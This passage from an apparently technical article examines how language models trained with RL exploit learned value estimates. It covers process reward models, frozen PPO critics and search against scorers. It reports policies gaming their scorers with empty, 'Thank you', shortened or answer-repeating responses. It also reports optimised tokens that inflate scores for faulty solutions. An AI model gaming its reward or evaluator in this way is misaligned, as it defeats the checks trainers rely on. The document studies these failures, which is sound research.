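| PPO | 12.9 | 64.1 | 39.5 |
| PPO, filtering the policy's data only | 13.9 | 60.7 | 41.7 |
| HL-Gauss PPO | 10.4 | 63.1 | 42.3 |
| VAPO, without one of its losses | 5.6 | 54.9 | 40.4 |
| EasyPPO | 14.8 | 65.5 | 43.2 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences could be chance. The stability result is stronger, since every other method collapsed on at least one task and EasyPPO never did. In a repeat on the programming task with three runs each, two of the runs that filtered only the policy's data collapsed, and none of the EasyPPO runs did.

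The critic's explained variance would have been a poor warning of policy collapse, because with HL-Gauss PPO on the programming task it approached 1 only after the policy had collapsed.

### Value estimates as rewards

Some developers use a learned estimate directly as the reward. Any error in the estimate is then an error in the reward, and the baseline theorem does not protect against it, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

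The most common example is process reward models, which score every step of a solution instead of only the finished response. Some estimate the probability of eventual success, which makes them value functions for whatever policy supplied their training data. Others identify the first mistake. Trainers usually freeze the weights of both kinds.

Cheng and colleagues trained a scoring model on human judgements of individual reasoning steps, then used its scores as rewards for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. With the usual return, which adds up the rewards of all later reasoning steps, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. The scoring model had given higher scores to reasoning steps that contained thinking about the problem than to those that contained attempts to solve it,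 so the mathematics model learned to produce thinking without solving anything.

Adding up value estimates across steps is a particularly bad way to turn them into a reward. If a scorer gives a solution an 80% chance of success after each of ten steps, the sum is 8, and splitting the same work into twenty steps doubles it. Adding up the changes in the estimate avoids this, because the intermediate values cancel and leave only the last estimate minus the first. But a model that can inflate the last estimate still gets the full benefit of that error.

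Cheng and colleagues instead use the lowest remaining score as the return, so a response's return can't exceed the score of its worst step. Training stayed stable for over 200 steps, and the best checkpoint reached 49.3%, slightly better than the 48.3% from training on correct answers. But at about step 270, the scorer's rewards rose while accuracy fell sharply. The model had started to write things like "Thank you" or nothing at all. The scorer processes text from left to right, so it can't detect that no solution will follow, and it didn't mark these steps as wrong. A failure of this kind occurred in every experiment that used only the scorer.

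Giving the model real answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this failure and raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of the improvement over training on correct answers came from AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems, but the combination also did best with the two other starting models.

Newer scorers have similar weaknesses. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained small models on competition problems with process reward models as the only reward. Rewards rose above 0.9, but accuracy stayed below 4%. The starting model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was already weak at such problems, so the result shows reward rising without real progress, not a loss of ability. They attribute 43% of the increase in reward to style. One scorer encouraged elaborate but faulty reasoning, and another encouraged saying so little that there was nothing to mark wrong.

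They also searched for text that raises the score of faulty solutions. Adding 100 optimised tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95 for a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer that estimates the chance of success. The same tokens raised scores from 0.31 to 0.92 on problems that the search hadn't used. For a 7-billion-parameter scorer from the same family, the attack raised the score from 0.29 to 0.35 at most. A different 7-billion-parameter scorer, which checks for mistakes and uses the lowest step score, gave lower scores after the attack. Scorers therefore differ a lot in how exploitable they are. Resistance to added tokens also doesn't guarantee resistance to a policy trained against the scorer, since this last scorer is the one that rewarded saying very little.

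The way a scorer is trained seems to affect how a policy exploits it. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the policy produced empty or nonsensical responses when the scorer had been trained on labels. When the scorer had been trained without labels, the policy took much longer to exploit it and wrote longer responses.

### A PPO critic as the reward

*Unlocking the Critic* provides the most direct test of whether a model can exploit a critic. Li, Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model and its critic with ordinary PPO on math problems, then froze the critic and used its estimate at the last token as the reward for further training.

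The critic was good by the usual standards. Trained on about 563,000 checked responses, it scored a correct response above an incorrect one 96% of the time, and 84% of the time when both were attempts at the same problem. But it was biased against longer responses. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, the correlation between length and score was −0.43.

The model quickly exploited this bias. In an early run with the raw score as the reward, responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps. The critic's average score exceeded the true success rate by 0.19 at the start and by 0.70 at the end. Accuracy on new problems fell by 17 points by step 100 and by 32 points by step 230.

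Li, Li and colleagues then subtracted an estimate of the length bias, varying the strength of the correction. They measured strength by how much the correction varied between responses to the same prompt, relative to the typical score gap between correct and incorrect responses.

| Strength of correction | Change in length | Best AIME 2026 accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
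| 16% | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

The starting model scored 21.2%, and PPO with the answer checker peaked at 25.0%. Training on the critic's scores with the strongest correction briefly reached 29.2%, though part of that lead is luck, because 29.2% is the best of many noisy evaluations on 30 problems. The model then began repeating its answer, and the average number of times a response stated it rose from 1.8 to 68. The critic's average score stayed within 0.075 of the true success rate throughout, so comparing only those two averages would not have revealed the problem.

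Turning the score into a yes-or-no reward worked much better. A response earned 1 if its corrected score was above a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the model gained nothing by raising the score further. Response length stayed within 13% of its starting value for over 300 steps. On four benchmarks the model averaged 41.1%, compared with 41.8% for PPO with real answers and 40.0% before this stage of training. PPO gained only 1.8 points, so the experiment doesn't show that a frozen critic could replace a checker when the model has more to learn.

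The threshold also became less accurate as the policy changed. At first, the share of responses it accepted was at most one percentage point higher than the true success rate. By step 300, the difference was about five points. Using real answers for a random half of the responses kept the difference to 1.3 points.

These experiments show that a critic's errors can redirect a model when the critic is frozen and its score is the reward. The result may not carry over to ordinary PPO, where the critic keeps training on real outcomes, and none of the PPO studies has tested this directly. Researchers could do so by sampling continuations from the prefixes that the policy has moved towards and checking whether the critic overvalues those prefixes more than others.

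### Choosing responses by their estimated value

A value estimate can also steer a model without further training. The simplest way is to generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score, which often helps. Cheng and colleagues generated 1,024 answers to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, with a 7-billion-parameter model and used their scorer to choose one. Accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 42.4% for a single answer and 57.4% for the most common answer.

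Picking the response with the highest of many noisy estimates tends to select an overestimated one, as in Q-learning. But only responses the model has written can be picked. If the model writes a particular nonsensical response once in a million attempts, that response will be among 1,024 samples only about 0.1% of the time. Training against the same scorer can make that response the model's most common one.

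Tree search weakens this protection because it selects at every step. Keeping the best of 16 candidates can make a given step up to 16 times as likely, so over 20 steps a solution could become up to $16^{20}$ (about $10^{24}$) times as likely. The search can then reach text that the model wouldn't normally produce and the scorer's training data wouldn't normally contain. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that standard tests of process reward models don't examine solutions that have been optimised against the scorer itself.

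### The argument about learned evaluators

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have generalised this concern. Any learned evaluator misjudges some options, and a system that searches for the highest evaluation will tend to find the overrated ones. It will find more of them as its search improves. Suppose no plan is worth more than 1, but the evaluator overrates one plan in 100,000 by 5. A search over ten plans will almost never include one of these, but a search over a million almost certainly will, and the system will choose it.

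Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made a version of this argument in essays published in 2022. He objected to designs in which an agent aims to find plans that a learned grader scores highly, because such an agent has a reason to look for inputs that fool the grader. He argued that an agent that cares about the outcome itself, and uses evaluations only as a guide, would have a reason to avoid plans it expected to fool its own judgement.

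A critic in PPO doesn't fit Turner's description of a grader very well. The language model never sees the critic's scores, can't search over them, and runs without the critic after training. The critic only affects how strongly an update reinforces what the model has already written. Some errors are therefore hard to find, because the model has to come across them by chance. Errors involving response length are easier to find because responses always vary in length. If shorter ones score a little higher, ordinary updates will keep making them shorter, so the model in *Unlocking the Critic* didn't need to intend to fool anyone.

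One objection to Turner's contrast is that an agent that cares about outcomes still has to compare plans, and that comparison will contain errors too. Caring about the right thing then helps only if the agent also limits its search or can recognise when its estimates are unreliable. Even an exhaustive search can't lose much if the errors are small everywhere, so the danger comes from rare, large errors, which a test on ordinary text is unlikely to reveal.

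Another response is to keep retraining the evaluator on the model's current outputs. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model that predicts how closely an AI judge's criticism matches a human's. This predictor is updated during training because it would otherwise become inaccurate as the judge's output changes. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that retraining can fail, since an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other may develop the same blind spots.

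Retraining can correct a critic's predictions of reward because the new labels are the rewards that the responses actually received. It may not correct a reward model, whose labels are somebody's judgements. If the judges make the same mistake as the reward model, more labels will reinforce it.
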